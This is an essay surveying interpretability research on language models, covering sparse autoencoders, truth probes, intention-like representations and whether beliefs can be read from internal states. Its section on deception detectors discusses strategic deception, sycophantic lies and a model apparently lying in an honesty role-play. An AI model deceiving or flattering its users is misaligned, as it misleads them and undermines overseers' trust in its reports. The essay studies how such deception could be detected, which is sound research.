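Researchers can't run these tests until they have chosen which parts to test, and since 2023 many have chosen features found by sparse autoencoders, the networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a few features at a time. Given activations *h*, a typical sparse autoencoder computes a strength *f*ⱼ, never below zero, for each feature *j*. It then rebuilds the activations as

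*ĥ* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*v*ₘ,

where each *v*ⱼ is a direction of length one. (Most versions also add a constant.) Training adjusts the strengths and directions to make

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

as small as possible on average. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how much this counts.

The network's output doesn't appear in this formula. In the original small network, the units (u, c, d) take the values (0, 0, 0) for input 0 and (1, 1, 0) for input 1. Two features, one for u and one for c, could rebuild these values exactly. For input 1, each would have a strength of 1, so the penalty would be 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between u and c could also rebuild them exactly, with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training would therefore favour the single feature. A researcher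 could easily label it, and ablating it would change the output, but it combines the unit that produces the output with one that has no effect on it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features that hardly affect the output to free parameters, because a researcher could change her description of them without worsening her predictions of the model's behaviour. They also point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that the network stores concepts as directions and that only a few are active at a time.

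The features also depend on the particular autoencoder. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis. Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained from different random starting values. According to Hu and colleagues, they found that individual features were unstable, but that groups of features covered the same *subspaces*, or sets of possible activations. If an explanation depends on one feature, researchers should check whether it still holds after retraining the autoencoder. If it doesn't, it may be better to cite the subspace.

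A feature that is easy to interpret may not reflect anything the network has learned. An older method, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly most influence a classifier's output. AI Frontiers describes a study in which researchers replaced layers of a trained classifier with random values and found that the maps barely changed. The maps looked sensible, but they can't have shown what the classifier had learned, because the random values had erased much of it.

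Sparse autoencoders could mislead us in the same way. Even in an untrained language model, the activations depend on which words go in. An autoencoder might therefore find a feature for Hebrew text in a model that can't predict Hebrew, because Hebrew letters produce different activations from Latin ones. Researchers can check for this by training a second autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights and comparing the features.

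In March 2025, DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. An autoencoder feature could play a part in refusals and still be a poor detector, so this result doesn't rule out that such features sometimes explain refusals. But harmful intent is something a safety researcher would particularly want these features to capture.

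### Choosing between explanations that pass

Two explanations of the same behaviour can both seem valid yet describe incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this happened when Bilal Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Dashiell Stander and colleagues in 2024 explained how a network performs the same mathematical task.

They begin with what an explanation must be like to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must be about the model itself, not the software that picks words from the model's probabilities or lets it use tools. It must refer to things that really exist in the model, describe a chain of causes without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out to be false. The absence of gaps seems better as an aim than as a requirement, because a literal requirement would exclude much of the best current work, including that of Lindsey and colleagues, whose method leaves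 a remainder that they can't interpret.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the steps of an explanation to match the steps inside the model, not only to give the same outputs. They define this *explanatory faithfulness* by how closely the activations that the explanation predicts match the model's own over some set of inputs. A false explanation can meet this definition perfectly. For example, someone might claim that the small network answers yes because c is 1. Her explanation is false, but it gives the right value for every unit and the right answer for both inputs. Elsewhere they say that the causal structure must match too, which rules her explanation out because it wrongly predicts that setting c to 0 would change the answer.

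For explanations that get this far, they propose a list of virtues taken from the philosophy of science. These include accuracy on the observations that the explanation was built to fit, success with new ones, simplicity, and explaining several things together. Another virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation *E* as hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

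log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where P(data | *E*) is the probability that *E* gives to what we observed, and *k*(*E*) is a measure of how complex *E* is.

For example, suppose someone explains a model's refusals by saying that it refuses harmful requests and no others, and that this rule is right 90% of the time. She tests it on twenty requests, and it is right about eighteen. With base-2 logarithms, the first term is 18 × log 0.9 + 2 × log 0.1, or about −9.4 bits. She could list the two failures as exceptions, which would raise this to about −3.0. But if it takes 12 bits to pick out one of 4,096 possible requests, the two exceptions add 24 bits of complexity and improve the first term by only 6.4, so the score falls. If she noticed that both failures were requests for fiction, she could instead add "unless it is for a story". If that adds only 5 bits of complexity, the score rises slightly.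 Her original rule was therefore not hard to vary, and she should adopt the amended one.

The calculation depends on how we measure complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that finding the right measure for interpretability is an open problem. We could count the things an explanation mentions, the bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that would produce it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.

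Some researchers are most hopeful about a method called compact proofs, which turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. A good explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. Without an explanation, we could prove the result by running the network on every possible input, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for models much larger than those tested so far.

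### Weighing simplicity against faithfulness

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a rule for trading simplicity against accuracy. Let *B* be everything that the network does and *E* an explanation of it. We can describe *B* by giving the explanation and then correcting its errors, so the length of the whole description is

L(*B*) = L(*E*) + L(*B* | *E*).

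L(*E*) is the complexity of the explanation. L(*B* | *E*) is the length of the corrections, which is small when the explanation is faithful. Scientists with noisy data often look for the theory that minimises a sum like this. But we can compute exactly what a network does, so Gauderis and colleagues treat the terms separately. A researcher decides how faithful an explanation has to be, then prefers the least complex one that is faithful enough.

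The explanation "It refuses harmful requests" is very short, but it needs corrections for requests that mention trapped nerves or contain strings of nonsense. A company that wants a model to answer customers' questions might accept it without those corrections. Someone who has to stop people from making nerve agents would set a stricter threshold and accept a longer explanation.

Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation to let us reconstruct what each part it mentions does. They allow researchers to test this on ordinary inputs alone or under interventions. The false explanation that cites c would pass again on ordinary inputs, so interventions are better for finding out why the network behaves as it does.

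Gauderis and colleagues divide complexity into the length of a description of the parts and their connections, which a computer can measure, and the difficulty of relating those parts to human concepts, which varies from person to person. Dividing a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it shortens the description by at least as much as it adds to the difficulty. If a new set of parts shortened the description by 1,000 bits but took 1,500 more bits to make sense of, we should keep the old set. In practice, nobody can measure the difficulty, so they suggest measuring description length in a way that favours parts we expect people to understand, such as those that are rarely active. This works only to the extent that people do find such parts easier to understand.

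### Might a large model be too complicated to explain?

AI Frontiers objects that there may be no explanation short enough to be useful. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is about a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, we could presumably have built a much smaller model. Similarly, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians in pictures, someone would have solved the problem long ago. A summary also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

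This is a good reason not to expect a short explanation of a whole model, but most explanations cover less. We can briefly explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", even though the same weights also let it add numbers and write Hebrew. Those abilities are as irrelevant to the answer as most facts about the particles in Putnam's peg. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) gives a similar reply to people who doubt there can be a theory of how networks learn. It points out that theories of small pieces of the process already help engineers choose settings for training large models, although nobody has a theory of a whole language model.

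Gauderis and colleagues cite a more general reason for hope, a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into parts that each depend on only a few variables. The number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, but it can still be large. If it grew as the cube of the size, a problem of size 100 could need a million parts. The parts also might not match any concept people have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that people could understand most of what matters in a model's behaviour, and they don't argue that it is true. If researchers repeatedly failed to find a simpler description of a model, that would be evidence against the conjecture for that model, though they might just have searched badly.

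The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because explaining one refusal doesn't let us predict what the model will do with a request unlike any that researchers have tried. Explaining more refusals helps only if the next request resembles one already explained.

AI Frontiers recommends studying models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. It favours *representation engineering*, in which researchers find a pattern across many units that corresponds to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. A pattern across thousands of units can itself be a component, so this approach is closer to studying components than it sounds.

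A direction that steers a model also has to pass the same tests. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers commonly assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in one layer and that this direction is the same in every context, but a concept may have no single representation. Even a direction that steers a model reliably could be like d in the small network. If an engineer finds that adding a direction makes her model refuse more often, she has a useful way to control it. To claim that the direction explains why the model refused a customer yesterday, she would have to rerun that request, check whether the direction is active when she doesn't add it, and test whether the model still refuses when she removes it and stops other parts from compensating.

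## Can beliefs and intentions be identified from a model's internal states?

An engineer may have good evidence that a direction in a model's activations carries the information that a request is harmful, and that this information leads the model to refuse. This evidence doesn't yet show that the model *believes* the request is harmful, because the same direction might be active when the model only supposes, for the sake of argument, that a request is harmful, or when it writes a thriller in which one character asks another for poison.

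Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should look for propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire and intention, as well as features. *Propositional interpretability* is his name for interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of these attitudes.

### What a log of attitudes would contain

Chalmers contrasts identifying beliefs and intentions with finding concepts, which is what researchers do when they identify a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. If a model's features for *kill* and *humans* are both active, it could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know whether the model believes a proposition or has it as a goal. A model that assesses loan applications might believe that banks often turn down members of a certain group, or it might have the goal of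 turning them down, and we would want to know which before letting it decide anything.

He proposes *thought logging* as a long-term aim. A second system would take in the facts about a network's computation, and perhaps about its surroundings, and list the network's attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move would win (with a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.8), the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A better log would also record which attitudes led to which others, and which mechanisms were responsible.

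No log could be complete, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. One remedy is to log only *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the time and which a network would hold in its activations. *Dispositional* attitudes persist when inactive, as when a sleeping person believes that Paris is the capital of France, and a network would hold them in its weights. But a log of occurrent attitudes, like a list of features, would leave out tendencies such as the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early.

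Chalmers takes the project from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Davidson had set a similar problem in which the interpreter knows only Karl's behaviour. Lewis admitted that his version was not a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about a person's brain. We do have nearly all the facts about a neural network's computation, but we lack a theory of which facts amount to which attitudes. Most theories that philosophers have proposed appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both, much as Harding does.

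### How close existing methods come

Chalmers examines a method called *causal tracing*. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer said "Paris", and restored the original values in one place at a time. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer brought "Paris" back. When they changed the weights there so that the model said "Rome", it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

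Although the edit looks like changing a single stored belief, much as Henry lost only the belief about his car keys, it seems to have changed what the model says after certain words, and some of what follows from that, without changing everything the belief would affect. When given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower, although a person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome would have.

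Probes can read a proposition if researchers choose it in advance. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes could identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations so that a probe would read a square as white instead of black, the network produced moves that suited the altered board.

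Probing for concepts one by one would not be enough to identify a proposition. The probes would find the same names and countries whether Greg lives in Italy and Maria in Japan or the other way round. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the model had bound to which country. Together, these probes can identify the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. This is the closest existing method to reading whole propositions, but it works only for the few kinds its designers prepared for.

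Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit, but they mostly find concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature reached its highest activation only when the bridge came up, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge when asked about the food at McDonald's. This is good evidence of what the feature represents, but not evidence that the model believed anything about the bridge. Chalmers adds that some features may not be concepts. The model's "sycophancy" feature is active when the model flatters people, but one can flatter someone without thinking about flattery.

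When language models reason in writing before they answer, the text already looks like a log of their goals and judgements. But it can be wrong about what led to the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did addition was, and it can leave out the most important factors.

These methods don't help much in telling a goal from a belief. Credences are hard to measure too. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) summarises an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that all three usual ways of measuring them are unreliable. If we ask a model how confident it is, chance affects the answer. If we ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, the result depends on how the software samples words. The probability a model gives to a token isn't its credence in a proposition either. For example, it might give "Paris" a probability of only 0.6 as the next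 word because it was also likely to begin its answer with "The city of".

### The conditions for belief

Most attempts to find beliefs in a network follow a pattern that Friedman and Duede describe. Researchers list what beliefs characteristically do, look for an internal state that does those things, and conclude that the state is a belief. They do the same for desires and intentions, with different lists. The conclusion follows only if nothing but a belief could do everything on the list.

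Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* lists four conditions for counting an internal state as a representation of belief. *Accuracy* requires the state to track the truth about things we would expect the model to know. *Coherence* requires the judgments read from the state to be consistent, so that if "Paris is in France" has a probability of 0.9, its negation has a probability of about 0.1. *Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the state to work across subjects. *Use* requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output.

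A state can meet these conditions to varying degrees. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) quotes Herrmann and Levinstein as saying that the better a state meets them, "the more helpful it is to think of the representation as belief-like". They don't think accuracy or coherence is enough alone. A direction that represented public opinion, for instance, could be fairly accurate and coherent regardless of what the model itself took to be true.

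Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation, let alone a uniform one. They want uniformity because it would let us find out what a model believes about subjects where we can't check its answers. This is a reason to hope that beliefs are uniform, but it doesn't show that they must be.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes did worse than chance on negations of their training statements. According to Millière and Buckner, the probes had apparently learned a feature that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. A probe that labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true fails on coherence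 as well as accuracy.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models have two truth directions. Along one, which I'll call *g*, true statements separate from false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, *q*, the separation reverses when the statement is negated. To see why this would mislead a probe, let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then roughly

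*tg* + *tsq*.

If a researcher trains a probe on affirmative statements only, *s* is always 1, so the true and false ones differ along *g* + *q*, and the probe will tend to measure that. On a negated statement, the activations contain *t*(*g* − *q*) instead, and the probe's reading is

*t*(*g* − *q*)·(*g* + *q*) = *t*(|*g*|² − |*q*|²).

If *q* is longer than *g*, the expression in brackets is negative and the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If they are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. A researcher who trains a probe on both kinds of statement can find *g*. The early probes therefore failed because they had found the wrong direction, and their failure doesn't show that no right direction exists.

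More recent research suggests that the choice of layer matters. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements separate new true ones from false ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer on, but in layers four to ten they rank nearly every true negated statement below the false ones. In the middle layers they handle both kinds well. This would make sense if *q* were longer than *g* early in the network and shorter later. A researcher who tested a probe only on affirmative statements would have had no reason to prefer a middle layer.

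### Where the evidence stands

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that large enough models have a linear truth direction that carries over from one set of statements to another, and that changing the activations along it can make a model treat a false statement as true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests the first claim by measuring how well a classifier can do from the wording alone. On most of the sets, this classifier does little better than chance. Trained on statements that one thing is larger or smaller than another and tested on statements about Spanish translations, it has an accuracy of 0.49. Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained and tested on the same sets, reach 0.97 on models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, so they must be using something other than wording.

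The probes do much worse when trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones. On the smaller model their accuracy is 0.07, which means they are nearly always wrong, like the early probes on negations. On the larger model it is 0.55, which is close to guessing. Training on both comparisons probably works better because the probe then can't rely on anything that reverses between them, as with training on both affirmative and negated statements.

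Detecting lies is a harder test for probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports experiments on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four and on some earlier tests of honesty, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. A probe trained on all these kinds of examples together did well on every kind, so there is a direction in the model's internal states that separates truth from falsehood across all of them.

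That result meets the uniformity condition in one sense, but not the one Herrmann and Levinstein need. If researchers have to include sycophantic lies in the training data to find a direction that detects them, they can't be confident that it will detect a kind of lie they haven't included. In the same experiments, probes trained on other falsehoods detected sycophantic lies better in models that had not yet been trained to chat. Training a model to be a good assistant seems to have made it represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

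For simple facts, recent probes do quite well on accuracy and, in the middle layers, on coherence under negation, but they are only partly uniform. There is least evidence that models use the states these probes find, although Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide some. A model that believed a bridge was closed should answer "true" when asked, but it should also suggest another route and warn people who planned to drive across. If an intervention changed only the true-or-false answer, we would have found only the state behind that kind of answer.

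### True, widely believed or merely accepted

Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained on true and false statements necessarily measures truth. Most of the true statements are also reasonable, widely known and believed by experts, so the probe could be tracking any of these properties. A similar problem arose with a model trained on Othello games, where researchers got very different results depending on whether they labelled the pieces "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

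Researchers can test some of the alternatives with statements for which those alternatives predict different results. If a model reliably corrects a popular misconception but its supposed truth direction classifies the misconception as true, the direction is probably tracking what people think. Separating truth from expert opinion is harder, because most of a language model's knowledge comes from what informed people have written. Perhaps researchers could give the model data from a new experiment that contradicts the experts. If the model draws the right conclusion and the direction classifies that conclusion as true, the direction can't be tracking only expert opinion.

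Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, distinguishes believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled when deciding what to do. A mechanic may think that a car's brakes are probably fine and still treat them as faulty until she has tested them. Her acceptance that they are faulty guides her behaviour, fits with other things she accepts, and may hold in many different situations. But she would stop treating the brakes as faulty if less depended on them, even if she learned nothing new about them, whereas her belief that they are probably fine should change only with the evidence.

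They think current probes are too coarse to make this distinction, and that designing suitable data would itself be a research task. This seems right about existing probes, but nothing about the method rules out making the distinction. A researcher could give a model the same evidence about the brakes in two requests, one about driving to work and one about moving the car a metre in a garage. A direction that changed with the stakes would look more like acceptance, while one that changed only when the researcher added evidence would look more like belief.

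Finding that a model's internal state changes with the setting would not settle whether that state is a belief. Some philosophers think that people's beliefs are fragmented, so that a person may believe different things in different settings. On that view, such a state could still be a belief.

### Planning a rhyme

Beliefs and intentions differ in what a person should do when they don't match the world. Someone who believes there is bread in the cupboard should change her mind if there isn't any, but if she intends to put some there, she should go to the shop. Iwan Williams asks whether language models have anything like intentions in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, and Friedman and Duede report his conclusions.

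Williams takes his conditions mainly from Bratman. An intention has a *directive function*, which is to bring the world into line with its content. It can concern something distant and be abstract enough that several actions would satisfy it. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) gives the example of intending to buy a loaf of rye bread and maybe something else. An intention also involves *commitment*. It ends deliberation, resists reconsideration and has to fit with the person's other intentions. It is also central to planning.

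One of his candidates is the *function vector*, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose a prompt lists a few words with their opposites, then gives a new word for the model to complete in the same way. The researchers find the attention heads that contribute most to the right answer, average each head's output over many such prompts, and add the averages to get a vector that represents the task. *Chatting with Bots* notes that inserting such a vector can start the task in a wide range of texts and disrupting it can stop the task, which is part of what we would expect an intention to do.

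The other candidate is a feature that directly affects which word comes next. Lindsey and colleagues found that before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words were already active, and that changing those features changed how it wrote the line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar results for models with as few as one billion parameters. Adding a vector at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme at the end of the second and the words leading up to it.

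Williams thinks both candidates have abstract content. They can also concern words at least ten tokens ahead, which is a short distance but suggests that longer ones are possible. He finds it plausible that they have a directive function, meaning that training produced them because of what they make the model do.

The rhyme features could also be predictions rather than intentions. When a model writes a text itself, predicting that a line will end in "hat" and intending it to end in "hat" have much the same effects. To tell them apart, a researcher could insert a few words that lead the line toward a different ending. The "hat" feature should then fade if the model only predicted "hat", whereas a model that intended to end on "hat" should try to steer the line back to that word.

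Williams finds the evidence weakest for commitment and planning. In Friedman and Duede's illustration, a model that has settled on "hat" often writes a line that would also suit "cat", and its representation of "cat" affects the words it chooses along the way. A person who had decided on "hat" would have stopped considering "cat". Function vectors and output features also don't fully exclude conflicting ones. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

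Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan available. Someone who intends to catch the 9:15 train may choose a route to the station that also passes the bus stop. This is a fair point about the evidence from "cat", but having a fallback is different from not having chosen. The traveller takes the train unless something prevents her, whereas someone who hadn't decided might turn toward the bus for no reason. Researchers could test for this difference by slightly weakening the "hat" feature halfway through the line. If the model usually still ended the line on "hat" unless the word no longer fitted, that would be some evidence of commitment. If the slight weakening was enough to make it end on "cat", there would be little reason to say it had chosen either word.

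### Testing a deception detector

Reliably reading a model's beliefs and intentions would be most useful for catching a model that is trying to mislead people. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve a goal. They argue that nobody can yet test a detector for it properly, because we lack examples that we know to be deceptive or honest.

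Some misleading behaviour is closer to a reflex than to strategic deception. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice will probably do so without trying to make Alice believe anything. To find out whether a model is deceiving someone strategically, we have to know how it would behave if it had different beliefs about that person.

Researchers often produce examples of deception by giving a model a part to play. In one honesty test, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini prompts from this test and asked who would be likely to write them, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. If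 Gemini took the exchange to be fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

In other cases the prompt seems to change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, and after the secret-agent prompts, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini. They conclude that Gemini may have believed it was Qwen. If so, anyone who labelled its answers as lies because it gives a different name elsewhere would have labelled honest answers as deceptive.

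Smith and colleagues take something like Dennett's intentional stance toward language models. We can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. For example, we can guess that a hungry dog wants food, and so learn from its movements where it thinks the food is. But we are usually unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. Its only actions in a conversation are what it writes, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no other behaviour to show which statement it believes.

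The obvious remedies have the same problem. Researchers could look for any statement that the model knows to be false, whether or not it means to deceive, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could use only cases in which the model writes in its reasoning that it plans to deceive someone, but they couldn't tell whether their detector would also catch deception that the model didn't write down. They could also train a belief into the model and then train it to lie about that belief, but to check that it had acquired the belief, they would need the methods they were trying to test.

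A detector trained on simple lies might still work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues say only that we can't currently show that it does. They think models that use software tools may provide better examples, because what a model does with a tool can contradict what it says. If a model told its user that it had deleted a file and then opened the file, we would have some evidence that it had been lying.

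### Representations without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein make the most general case that language models have internal representations of the world. They take five conditions for representation from different theories and argue that models meet all of them. Probes show that activations carry information about the world, and interventions show that these activations affect what models write. The Othello network and others like it appear to reason from what they represent. A model's representations of colours and directions relate to one another much as the colours and directions themselves do. Lastly, training keeps whatever helps a model succeed, much as evolution does.

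Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that the Othello network relies on many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than one consistent picture of the board. This doesn't weaken the evidence that the network represents individual squares, but it makes it less clear that the network reasons about the board as a person would.

Even if all five conditions hold, Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that language models have beliefs and desires. Almost every theory of belief and desire also requires stable dispositions to act. To have a desire, a model would have to choose its words in ways that promote some goal, and keep doing so when irrelevant details of the situation change. They think models' behaviour in games suggests this but doesn't establish it, partly because small changes in a prompt can change a model's output. Suppose a model playing a bargaining game held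 out for a high price, but accepted almost any offer when the same rules were worded differently. Even if researchers found a feature for high prices that affected its offers in both versions, it would be hard to say that the model wanted a high price.

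## Can behaviour alone justify a psychological explanation?

Suppose a model held out for a high price however anyone worded the rules of the bargaining game. Goldstein and Levinstein would still want to know about its internal representations before saying that it wanted a high price. *Interpretationists* think the behaviour could be enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, according to which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

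On this view, having beliefs means being predictable in this way, rather than having hidden internal states that successful prediction reveals. An engineer who had seen a model refuse enough requests could therefore conclude that it believed they were harmful, without examining its activations.

Interpretationism may seem to make beliefs too easy to have. We can predict a rock's behaviour perfectly by supposing that it wants to stay where it is and believes it can do so by lying still. Interpretationists need a reason to attribute beliefs to people but not to rocks.

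### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) thinks beliefs are real in the way that centres of gravity are, because they let us describe a real pattern in what people do. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a piece of the object, but it is useful for predicting when the object will tip over. He contrasts it with "Dennett's lost sock center", the equally well-defined but useless point at the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost.

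His test for a real pattern is whether there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, each row having ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. Listing the dots takes 900 bits, whereas the rule takes far fewer. Now suppose a printer flips some of the dots at random. By a standard result in information theory, if it flips a proportion *n* of them, the exceptions take about

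900 × (−*n* log₂ *n* − (1 − *n*) log₂(1 − *n*))

bits to describe. That is about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong and about 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong it is the full 900, so the rule saves nothing and the pattern has gone.

The rock fails a similar test, since no psychological description could be shorter than "it stays where it is". For people, a psychological description is far simpler than a physical one. We can predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, but nobody could work this out by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

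Dennett also describes a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A large enough arrangement of cells, perhaps ten trillion, could run any computer program, including one for chess. An observer could predict the program's next move either by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps or by asking what a good player would do. The second method is much faster, though it can fail if the program plays badly or a stray cluster of cells collides with it.

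Observers may reasonably differ about how many errors to tolerate. In another of Dennett's examples, one gambler bets on a simple pattern and expects many exceptions, while another bets on a complicated pattern with fewer exceptions. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them has found the real pattern. This suggests that two different accounts of someone's beliefs could both be right, though that is harder to accept when they disagree about whether the person lied.

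Nothing inside the system has to resemble the pattern, as with the chess program that brought its queen out early. Dennett compares this to a bird's wing, which conforms to principles of aerodynamics that are not explicitly represented anywhere in the bird.

A pattern may also come only from how we read the data, as with the programs that a rock supposedly runs. Goedecke gives the example of an endless row of zeros in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*. The row "contains" the prime numbers if we choose which positions to read. Dennett's test can deal with this if we count the length of the instructions for reading the data as well as that of what we read.

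### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder test whether attributing beliefs to language models helps predict what they do, without claiming that interpretationism is true. For each case, they suppose that the model has a degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, in a claim such as "this patient has chronic kidney disease". They can't observe *z*, so they ask the model sixteen questions about the patient, each in a separate conversation, and check whether one value of *z* accounts for all the answers.

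Three of the questions ask how likely the disease is: as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen ask for a decision. One simply asks whether to screen the patient, and the remaining twelve supply a rule in one of three forms. The model may have to screen if the probability is above a threshold, accept or decline a bet, or treat a missed case as several times worse than an unnecessary screening. A bet that wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not is worth taking when

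*pr* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 1/(*r* + 1),

where *p* is the probability of disease. With *r* = 4 this gives 20%, so a model that cares only about its average result should make the same choice when told to screen at 20%, when offered four points to one, and when told that a missed case is four times as bad. Smolin and Wilder also used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

They asked nine models these questions about 500 patients from an American health survey. They also asked about 500 positions from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and about 500 comparisons from social-science experiments, where the model had to predict which of two conditions would produce the higher average.

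### Why the link from belief to action needs limits

If the single number *z* could have any relation to the answers, it could fit any set of them, however incoherent, because its first binary digit could encode the answer to one yes-or-no question, its second digit the answer to another, and so on. Checking the predictions on answers that weren't used to choose *z* rules out this encoding, but not every odd relation. For instance, a model might recommend screening when it thought the disease very unlikely or very likely, but never in between. We could predict its choices from *z*, but we could hardly say that it was acting sensibly on its belief.

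Smolin and Wilder therefore require that a higher *z* always makes a "yes" more likely. For decision *j*, if *P* is the probability that the model says yes, their formula is

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), with β*ⱼ* > 0.

If α is 5.5 and β is 4, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is about 0.2. It says yes about 4% of the time when *z* is 0.1 and about 89% of the time when *z* is 0.3. A larger β would make the switch from no to yes sharper. They also assume that the model's stated probability is *z* on average, which sets the scale of *z*.

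They estimated these quantities from some of the cases. In the cases they had set aside, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder measure success partly by how often the prediction puts two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, while predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Scores for weaker models were much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible link, hardly improved the predictions.

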